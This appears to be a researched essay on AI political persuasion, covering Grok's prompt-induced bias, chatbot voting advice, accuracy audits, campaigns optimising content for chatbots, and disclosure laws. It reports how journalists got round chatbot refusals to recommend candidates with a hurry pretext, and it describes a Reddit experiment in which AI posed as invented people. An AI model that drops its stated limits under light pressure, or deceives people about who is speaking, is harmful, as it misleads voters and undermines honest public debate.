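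Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did so. To test whether they hadn't noticed, Röttger and colleagues showed new writers a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. When the models were instructed to preserve the writer's position, the exaggeration fell only from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be chance.

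A more elaborate method did work, but a company that adopted it would have a product that fewer people liked. The AI wrote several drafts, and a second system chose the one that readers would probably see as closest to the writer's real position. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but the drafts also seemed less clear and less confident, and writers preferred the AI's text in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent.

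The distortions may also affect readers. In a game where readers could entrust up to 20p of real money to the writer of a paragraph, they gave 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. In a separate test with nearly 8,000 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. That is small compared with the roughly nine points that chatbots achieved in conversation, but these texts came from people who had only wanted help with their writing.

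The AI was more persuasive only where it had changed readers' impressions a lot, and there its advantage was 2.9 points. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself persuades. But the AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and their design does not rule out that the advantage in those cases came partly from comparing a competent paragraph with a poor one.

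### How a small push could spread

To find out what would happen if one biased tool edited posts across a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person in the model starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people read their contacts' posts and form a new opinion, which is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions they have just read:

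new opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' posts

The symbol λ stands for stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 never moves, and someone with λ close to 0 drifts with their contacts. The AI enters between what people think and what others read:

opinion in the post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the only opinion its editing doesn't change, and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls every other opinion towards that point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose own opinion stays fixed.

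Suppose a town is evenly divided over the tram, with an average opinion of 0.5. Let λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.8, so that the AI moves each post a fifth of the way towards a fairly favourable view. A writer at 0.5 then publishes a post at 0.56, which makes the one-off bias 0.06. Readers give their own starting opinions a weight of 0.3, so the town's average after one round is 0.542. In the second round people write from 0.542, and the AI raises their posts to about 0.594, which brings the average to 0.566. The average reaches 0.579 after three rounds and settles at about 0.595.

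The long-run shift is therefore about 0.095, or 1.6 times the one-off bias. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the multiplier is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which in this case is 0.7 divided by 0.44. Stubborn people reduce it. With λ = 0.6 and everything else the same, the shift would be only 0.035, less than the one-off bias, so the network would dampen the AI's push instead of amplifying it.

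Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million links. They replaced the simple formula for the AI with curves estimated from Gemma's actual edits, and assumed that some users edited every post with Gemma while the rest never did. When 60 per cent of users did so, the average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side.

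These simulations used a real map of connections and real edits, but the users' opinions, stubbornness and reactions were all assumed. The simple formula gives a multiplier near nine only if people give their own starting opinion a weight of about a tenth or less, which seems low for abortion. Other researchers have checked the original Friedkin–Johnsen model against human groups, but nobody has tested the version with AI on a live platform, as Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge.

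The model also leaves out news, rival tools with different biases, and readers who discount a post because it sounds machine-written. The simple formula pulls strong opinions on both sides towards ν, so a very enthusiastic post becomes slightly milder, whereas AI made writers seem more extreme to Röttger's readers. The estimated curves don't have this restriction. The model does show that a bias too small to notice in any single post can grow if people are fairly easily influenced and most of them use the same tool.

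### One sentence in Grok's instructions

X has a button labelled "Explain this post", which asks Grok for background on another user's post. X publishes the template of instructions that the button sends to Grok, so outsiders can repeat the process. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each post five times, and Grok gave three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4, a different company's model, classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or doing neither.

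For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post, 10 per cent opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for the repeated runs, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

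The template contains four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the posts again. The third guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points of bias: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) Without it, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline that asked for scientific evidence made Grok take sides more often but did not produce the same bias.

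The sentence does not mention abortion, and it includes a request for objectivity. Nobody reading it would have been sure which way it would push, and the audit does not show that anyone at X wanted this result. The bias may be an unintended effect of a deliberate choice of tone.

But an owner who did want to tilt the answers could use the same procedure. The company would write ten versions of a sentence, run each on a few hundred posts, and keep the one that leaned the way it wanted. The change would need no retraining, would reach every user at once, and could be undone the day after an election. Grok's claims could all still be accurate, because the tilt would come from which facts it included. If X had kept its template secret, the researchers could still have measured the tilt, but they couldn't have traced it to a sentence.

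The audit covers only one topic and posts from 2016. It used Grok through the company's paid developer interface, not the button itself. It also measured what Grok wrote, not whether it changed any reader's opinion.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some voters ask a chatbot directly whom to vote for. Before Britain's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had done this and one in seven were open to it, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025.

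To test what these voters would get, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match a voter's answers to the parties' positions. It reported in *AP warns* (2025) that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56 per cent of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

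Polls at the time gave the two parties 20 and 16 per cent of the vote, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). The comparison is only weak evidence of bias, because good advice should fit the person who asks, not the national polls. A stronger sign is that several parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first even when the testers entered views that exactly matched those parties' positions.

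The authority blamed the way chatbots work, since they rely on training data that nobody can check and on web pages that may be wrong or out of date. It did not accuse the companies of favouring anyone. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes another Dutch test, in which ChatGPT named the centrist party D66 in three-quarters of cases and Grok usually named the centre-right VVD. Neither party often came first in the authority's test. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the chatbot and on how the tester words the question, which fits accident better than a plan.

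An accidental bias can still benefit the same parties every time. IO+ suggests that chatbots favour large parties because people discuss them more online. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to the chatbots having little information about local parties. A new party would suffer most, just when it most needs voters to hear of it.

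Some people have built voting aids on top of these models. In February 2026 Dutch local media reported that such tools had recommended parties that weren't standing. In written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the interior minister said that even very strict instructions did not make the tools' answers reliable. He added that no Dutch authority had the power to act against an AI voting aid that was unreliable or opaque. The government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral, and he was considering whether it still should.

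Developers have trained their chatbots to decline requests for voting recommendations, but the refusals are easy to get round. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, journalists posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots for recommendations before the 2026 midterm elections. All five declined at first. When the journalists said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave them names, but Gemini did not. Claude told one of them that it would not say whom to vote for, but later listed the most left-leaning candidate in each race.

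The list may not have been a bad answer. The voter had said that abortion rights mattered most to her and had asked which candidates were furthest to the left. If the list was accurate, it did roughly what a party label does. Erikson defends such help more broadly, because the older matching websites mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at any hour and without judgment. Brazil's electoral court banned all chatbot voting advice in March 2026, which Erikson thinks goes too far.

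### Wrong deadlines

Mistakes are easier to count in answers about how to vote, because those questions have correct answers. Dewey Square Group, a political consultancy, is testing seven chatbots and AI search tools for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions from real voters. NPR reports that in October 2026, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were out of date or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained an error that could make somebody miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1 per cent of answers had a clear factual error.

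Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting rules, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude told a voter in Michigan that the deadlines for registering online and by post were later than they were. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some tests used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

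Other studies found different error rates. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5 per cent of the answers it evaluated, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). The same chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about elections even when the testers insisted. The studies used different questions and probably different definitions of an error, so the figures don't show that one group of chatbots was six times worse than another.

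A wrong voting deadline can keep anyone from voting, but it can favour one party if it mainly misleads one group of voters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, checked 2,400 questions and answers from six models about elections in ten states. Mundo Now reports that performance in English and Spanish differed by 16 per cent on average on some general questions. If answers in one language are regularly worse, voters who rely on that language will make more mistakes, which could change a close result even if nobody tried to influence it.

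### Writing for the chatbot

Because voters ask chatbots about candidates, campaigns now write material for chatbots to find and repeat. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of designing web pages to rank well in search results. It works because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and developers train new models on text from the web.

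Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a harmless case. Run for Something, a left-leaning group that helps people stand for office, built a tool called CampSight to track what chatbots say about candidates. One candidate for the board of Denver's regional transit district learned from it that chatbots had almost no information about his race. He got profiles on Ballotpedia, an elections reference site, for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. Voters who asked chatbots about the race afterwards were more likely to get a correct answer.

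A campaign that wants voters to hear only its own version can use the same method. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group, the consultancy that ran the accuracy tests, says candidates increasingly ask how to improve what AI says about them. He says they need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". A group with money could, for example, publish hundreds of accurate pages about an opponent's weakest vote and wait for chatbots to draw on them.

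Chatbots seem most exposed to manipulation on the questions where campaigns have the most to gain. When the testers asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources than usual. When asked who was winning a race, all of them commonly cited betting markets, where a wealthy supporter can try to move the odds by placing large bets.

The chief technology officer of Run for Something told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and he builds a tool for exercising that control. If he is right, campaigns can deliberately steer a chatbot's answers without its maker's involvement. Voters then read the campaign's message in the chatbot's neutral tone, with no sponsor named, and may never look at the page it came from.

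Advertising could give chatbot makers a reason to steer conversations towards subjects where they can place advertisements. OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT in July 2026, when Erikson set out the dangers. A company could also let sponsors pay to have political content suggested within an answer, or let a campaign present different values to different groups of voters. Erikson describes these as risks and does not name any company that has sold political content in a chatbot's answers.

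Voters are used to labelled advertisements next to search results, and one next to an AI's answer would be much the same. Payment that changed the answer itself would be harder to detect. If a landlords' association paid for its study to be cited first in answers about rent control, a tenant who asked would see a paragraph citing a study, just as she would if nobody had paid.

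## How much harmful influence is in fact lawful?

If a sponsored study in a chatbot's answer turns a tenant against rent control, it may do some harm without breaking any law. Nobody can yet say how much influence of this kind there is. Estimating the total would require knowing four things: how many people the influence reaches, how much it changes their opinions, what share of that change is harmful, and what share of the harmful part is lawful. Experiments have measured how much opinions change. Figures for reach are incomplete, and many come from companies that sell the service. The harmful share depends on what counts as harm, and the lawful share depends on the country and on facts that outsiders rarely know, such as who paid.

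The calculation would be simple. Suppose an AI agent talks to 20,000 of a city's 200,000 voters and moves each of them five points against the tram, an average shift of half a point across all voters. If harmful messages caused a fifth of that shift, and three-quarters of that fifth came from lawful ones, the lawful harm would be 0.075 points. This figure would mean little without agreement on how to recognise a harmful message.

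### Three tests of harm

A test based on false beliefs is the easiest to apply. Researchers can ask people factual questions before and after they hear a message, and count the message as harmful if their answers become less accurate. An agent that gave only facts about tram crashes would fail this test if its listeners came to believe that trams kill more people than cars.

The test also counts harm that nobody intended. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found AI answers about when, where and how to vote to be accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time. If an inaccurate answer gave someone the wrong date, the test would count that as harm, although California's ban covers only deliberate deception. But the test needs an agreed answer to check beliefs against, and many political questions, such as whether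 a tram is worth the money, have none.

A test based on bypassed judgement is closer to what most people mean by manipulation, and it would cover the crash photographs the campaign sent to the grieving resident. But someone has to decide whether each message bypassed the listener's judgement, and human judges in Google DeepMind's experiments disagreed about the difficult examples. A count based on this test would therefore vary with the judges.

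Influence can also be judged by who can afford it, regardless of the message. If a landlords' association can pay for a million conversations and the tenants can't pay for any, the result is unfair on this view even if every word is true. Spending is easy to count but is a poor measure of influence. More than 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

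The share of harmful influence that is lawful depends heavily on the test of harm. Almost all influence that is harmful by the test of unequal power is lawful in the United States, because American governments may not cap independent political spending. The share would be lower by the test of false beliefs, because fraud, defamation and lies about voting procedures are illegal, but most false political claims would still be lawful.

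### The vaccine posts that nobody flagged

Harmful influence is easier to identify with vaccines, because most people would agree that a message did harm if it persuaded someone to refuse a safe vaccine during a pandemic, however it did so. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how much links shared on Facebook reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. It covered content from the first three months of 2021, which people had written without generative AI.

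Allen, Watts and Rand defined the impact of a link as the number of people who saw it combined with its effect on them. To measure the effect, they showed survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links, and weighted each prediction by how often Facebook users had seen the link.

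CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance much more than outright lies did* reports that links fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. The flagged links did more damage per view, but unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous, many from respected news outlets, received hundreds of millions of views. Averaged over Facebook's 233 million American users, the unflagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points and the flagged links by 0.05, a ratio of 46 to one. More than 50 million users saw one *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

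Jennifer Allen, quoted in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), roughly estimates that about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated if they hadn't seen the unflagged stories. Her political example is the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 presidential election, which was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

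The lawful share of the harm was probably higher than 98 per cent, the figure obtained by dividing 2.28 by the combined 2.33. That calculation counts every post flagged by fact-checkers as unlawful, but American law protects most false statements about vaccines.

Not all of the unflagged effect was necessarily harmful. A newspaper ought to report that officials are investigating a doctor's death, and a reader who becomes more cautious as a result has used her judgement, even if badly. The effects are also predictions of whether people intended to get vaccinated after reading a headline, not records of whether they did.

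The study can't show how much AI influence is lawful, but researchers could apply its method to chatbots. They would need to know what a chatbot tells people about a contested subject, how many people receive each answer, and how the answers change their beliefs. A chatbot's answer may have only one reader, and outsiders can't look it up as they can a newspaper headline, so only the company that runs the chatbot can count how many people received similar answers.

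### Which known cases broke the law?

No total is available, so the best evidence is a handful of documented cases. The table sorts five of them by legal status.

| Case | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that text American voters for campaigns, 2026 | Lawful if they follow state disclosure rules | Ordinary campaign speech, even at this scale |
| AI-generated attack advertisements in the 2026 midterms | Mostly lawful, some disputed | No federal law on AI in elections; state deepfake laws vary, and judges have blocked two |
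| University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, 2024 to 2025 | Disputed | It broke Reddit's rules, and Reddit also called it illegal |
| TikTok campaign in Romania's 2024 presidential election | Partly unlawful, partly disputed | Undeclared money broke election law; the persuasion itself is harder to classify |
| Covert Iranian and Russian operations, 2026 | Depends on the target and method | Britain has an offence of foreign interference; the United States bans foreign election spending but not all foreign propaganda |

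The text messages are the closest that real politics has yet come to the persuasion experiments. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts had an AI agent text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, who won easily. The agent introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters". *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that, according to the group, it texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 replied.

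Convos, which supplied the software, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). The agents also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this information in later messages. North Dakota and California require the agents to identify themselves in their first message. Some of the firms' clients don't want to be named, partly because they don't know how voters will react.

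The Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments for several months on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, without telling anyone in advance. Some of the accounts used invented identities, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, an AI guessed people's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish. If an American campaign did the same thing, *Alvarez* would probably protect much of the lying, and Reddit would be left to enforce its own rules.

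In December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed in the polls, had come first after a surge of TikTok videos, although he declared no campaign spending. The court cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. The same videos would have been much harder to object to if he had declared and labelled everything. The court did not estimate how many votes the videos changed.

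In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives from using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Most of the articles were about relations between the United States and Iran rather than the midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The American ban on foreign election spending would therefore not cover much of this work.

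Most covert operations seem to have reached fewer people than lawful campaigning did. CNA reports that in early October 2026 the Russian operation Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X aimed at the United States, Israel and France. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles. Meanwhile, American campaigns openly bought $187 million of AI-generated advertising.

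This resembles the vaccine study, where unflagged material had the largest effect. Romania is the obvious exception, because the videos there reached a large share of the electorate. The table can't include undetected operations, so it probably understates the amount of unlawful influence.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept that a chatbot can change someone's mind and still doubt that chatbots will sway many people. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who are willing to do so. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If so, a typical message that everyone sees will usually have more effect than a very persuasive one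 that few people see.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed opinions about as much as videos of human advocates or real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both methods raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

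Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited users to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. When they offered $1 to take part, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. They estimate that showing this offer to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would win around 57,000 votes.

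They estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. These estimates assume that a chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in the experiments, while an advertisement would keep only 1 per cent of its effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. At the median guess of 14 per cent, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, which strengthens their conclusion that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. That conclusion is less certain for newer models, because later experiments found AI more persuasive than skilled human campaigners.

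The text messages of 2026 had a similar response rate. In Wisconsin, fewer than one in a hundred recipients replied. Vector Political, another firm in the business, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. These are the companies' own figures, and a reply is not necessarily a conversation, since it may just be a request to stop texting.

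Voters won't have more time to listen if campaigns use more agents. One woman in Ohio told Javaid that she received up to five political texts a day and was "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". If every campaign buys an agent, each may get less attention than the early adopters did.

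Few voters sought political advice from AI. In mid-October, 8 per cent of the 5,273 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Two-fifths of these users, or about 3 per cent of adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that in May, 15 per cent of registered voters had said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, though that poll asked a different question of a different group.

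Earlier fears about targeted advertising also turned out to be exaggerated. After the 2016 election, many people believed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, had used their psychological profiles to win votes for Trump. Britain's Information Commissioner later found that the firm had mostly used commonly available techniques, and that some of its own staff doubted how well they worked. In the large British experiment of 2025, tailoring an AI's messages to each person added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Kalla and David Broockman had earlier reviewed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns does little to persuade voters in general elections.

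The 2026 midterms also seem to support the sceptics. Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Republicans bought most of the advertisements, but the Democrats won a landslide. Strategists told KPBS that the advertisements hadn't swayed voters, partly because many were absurd. One showed four left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse, plotting to take over Michigan.

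The strategists gave opinions, and none had measured an effect. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and discontent with the party could easily have hidden an effect of a point or two. Short videos that viewers recognise as fake are also poor evidence about long conversations.

Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that he worries less about changed votes than about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. He said fakes let people dismiss real evidence as made up. He also thought it was too early to say whether the safeguards around the midterms had worked, because researchers depend on social media companies for the data.

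### One conversation, averaged over an electorate

Figures from the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers illustrate the sceptics' argument. One conversation with the AI moved people 12.9 points, of which 1.9 lasted until the follow-up. If 5 per cent of voters have one such conversation, the average shift across the electorate is 0.65 points at first (0.05 × 12.9) and about 0.1 points months later (0.05 × 1.9).

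At the Wisconsin response rate of 0.9 per cent, the initial shift among everyone who received a text would be 0.12 points. If everyone in Pew's 8 per cent had a full conversation that pushed them the same way, the shift would be about one point.

These averages rest on assumptions that favour a large effect. The 12.9-point figure is for policy proposals, not candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and an effect of that size on 5 per cent of voters would produce an average shift of only 0.2 points. The calculation also assumes that every agent works for the same side. If both sides use them, some of the movement cancels out, as it does with other campaign methods.

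### Close elections, daily use and the companies in between

A tenth of a point can still matter in a close election. Campaigns don't spread their effort evenly across states, so a national average understates what they can do in one state. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had held a full conversation, and if one in twenty had changed their vote, as Chen and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the agent would have gained Taylor 500 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But Joe Biden won Wisconsin by more than 20,000 votes in 2020, and an agent with this response rate would have had to text over 40 million people to gain that many votes.

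Many small influences can tip a close election. Rain on polling day or a badly designed ballot paper might move 500 votes. The possibility that AI could do the same is a good reason to want honest conversations in the last week of a campaign, but it doesn't show that AI is a greater threat than other influences of the same size.

Repeated use is a better reply to the sceptics, because their figures assume a single conversation. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots and 24 per cent used them daily. About 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. These people use AI without anyone having to text or pay them.

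Repeating a conversation every month might eventually keep most of its original effect in place. In the British experiment of 2025, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the same share survived every month, and each monthly conversation added as much as the first, the total just after each conversation would approach 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. Just before the next one, it would have fallen to about 0.7 times the effect of a single conversation.

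Each later conversation probably adds less than the first, since the best arguments are no longer new by the fifth. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who study partisan news have generally accepted that its effects add up over repeated exposures, but it treats this as an assumption that needs testing. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, though they add that long relationships would be expensive for a campaign to maintain.

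The companies that own the popular chatbots don't have that expense, because their users already come back every day. Pew found that 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT and 24 per cent used Gemini. If ChatGPT's answers moved its users by one point in the same direction, the average shift across all adults would be 0.44 points. A campaign whose conversations moved people by 12.9 points would have to hold them with 3.4 per cent of all adults to match that, which is nearly four times the share of recipients who replied in Wisconsin. Rival campaigns would normally try to rebut each other, but someone who uses only one chatbot may never see a different answer.

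This estimate is probably too high, because most people don't use ChatGPT for politics. In the chatbot records that Jonathan Nagler of New York University analysed, between 5 and 18 per cent of queries were political, and most of those were requests for plain facts, according to Bode and Groome. If only the 8 per cent of adults who asked chatbots about the election moved by one point, the average shift across all adults would be 0.08 points. A consistent slant would also be risky for a company, since outsiders can put the same questions to its chatbot and publish the results.

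None of the cases in the table involves a company that slanted its own chatbot to change a vote. A company that did this by choosing which true facts the chatbot mentions would very probably be acting lawfully in the United States. Users might form no false beliefs and weigh every answer carefully, and the slant would then count as harm only under the test of unequal power.

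## What could new laws do without banning persuasion?

Legislators can regulate the conditions under which AI persuades people, such as whether people know who is behind it, what data it has about them, who pays for it and whether outsiders can check it. A law against harmful persuasion would have to define the harm, and the available definitions either miss most of it or lead different judges to different conclusions.

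In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered four options: banning persuasive AI, making AI identify itself, building AI that tells the truth, and using liability and consumer protection law. They concluded that none would be airtight. A ban had the most obvious problem, because almost anything can persuade someone. Thailand's government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad to improve the country's image. A ban on every form of persuasion would also outlaw much of AI. Burtell and Woodside expected identification to help a little, but warned that an AI might still persuade people who knew what it was. Several legislatures have since required identification, and researchers have tested whether it works.

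### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, shows how little an identification rule may cover. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law applies to online accounts that run wholly or almost wholly without a person, and that it exempts the platforms that host them. A campaign whose staff approve each reply could argue that its agent isn't a bot. The landlords' association might also escape liability if its 5,000 invented tenants stated only true facts about the rent cap, because *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law) requires an intent to deceive people about a message's content.

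As enacted, the law set no penalty of its own. Public prosecutors can use the state's general unfair competition law, but a private person can sue under that law only if she has lost money or property, and a deceived voter usually hasn't. A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have closed some of these gaps. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked what they were, and never pose as human. The committee approved the bill by 13 votes to 0. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410* (2025) then warned that the bill's new civil penalty could add court cases at significant cost. LegiScan's *CA AB410* shows that the bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

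State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The Forum's analysis, *The Chatbot Moment*, sorts the year's bills into six themes, which include age checks and professional licensing but not elections. New Jersey's A 4729, however, would require disclosure when generative AI operates a chatbot that provides election information. Its latest step was a referral to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 11 May 2026, according to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026). Maine has enacted a disclosure rule, but it would not cover a campaign's AI agent. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, the rule applies only to trade and commerce, and only when a reasonable consumer would take the chatbot for a person.

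Labelling a message as AI-written seems to have almost no effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Only 31 per cent of those who saw no label guessed that an AI was the author, so the label told many people something new.

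*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews some older studies that found people rate the same argument as less persuasive when it has an AI label. But such ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changes people's minds.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations a week before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label in the EU's design, shown on a card before the chat and a banner during it. In every group, including the one that saw no label, at least 98 per cent said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5 per cent remembered seeing one.

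Labels may still help against invented neighbours, because a voter who learns that 5,000 tenants are bots will stop counting them, even if she still finds their arguments good. Neither experiment tested this.

An American court would probably accept a one-line label on all automated accounts, because it is short and factual and leaves the person behind the account anonymous. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2996* (2026), which requires a statement on political advertisements that AI has wholly or substantially generated, is more open to legal challenge because it singles out political speech. The Department of Justice also set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* includes bot disclosure laws among the task force's targets.

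### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

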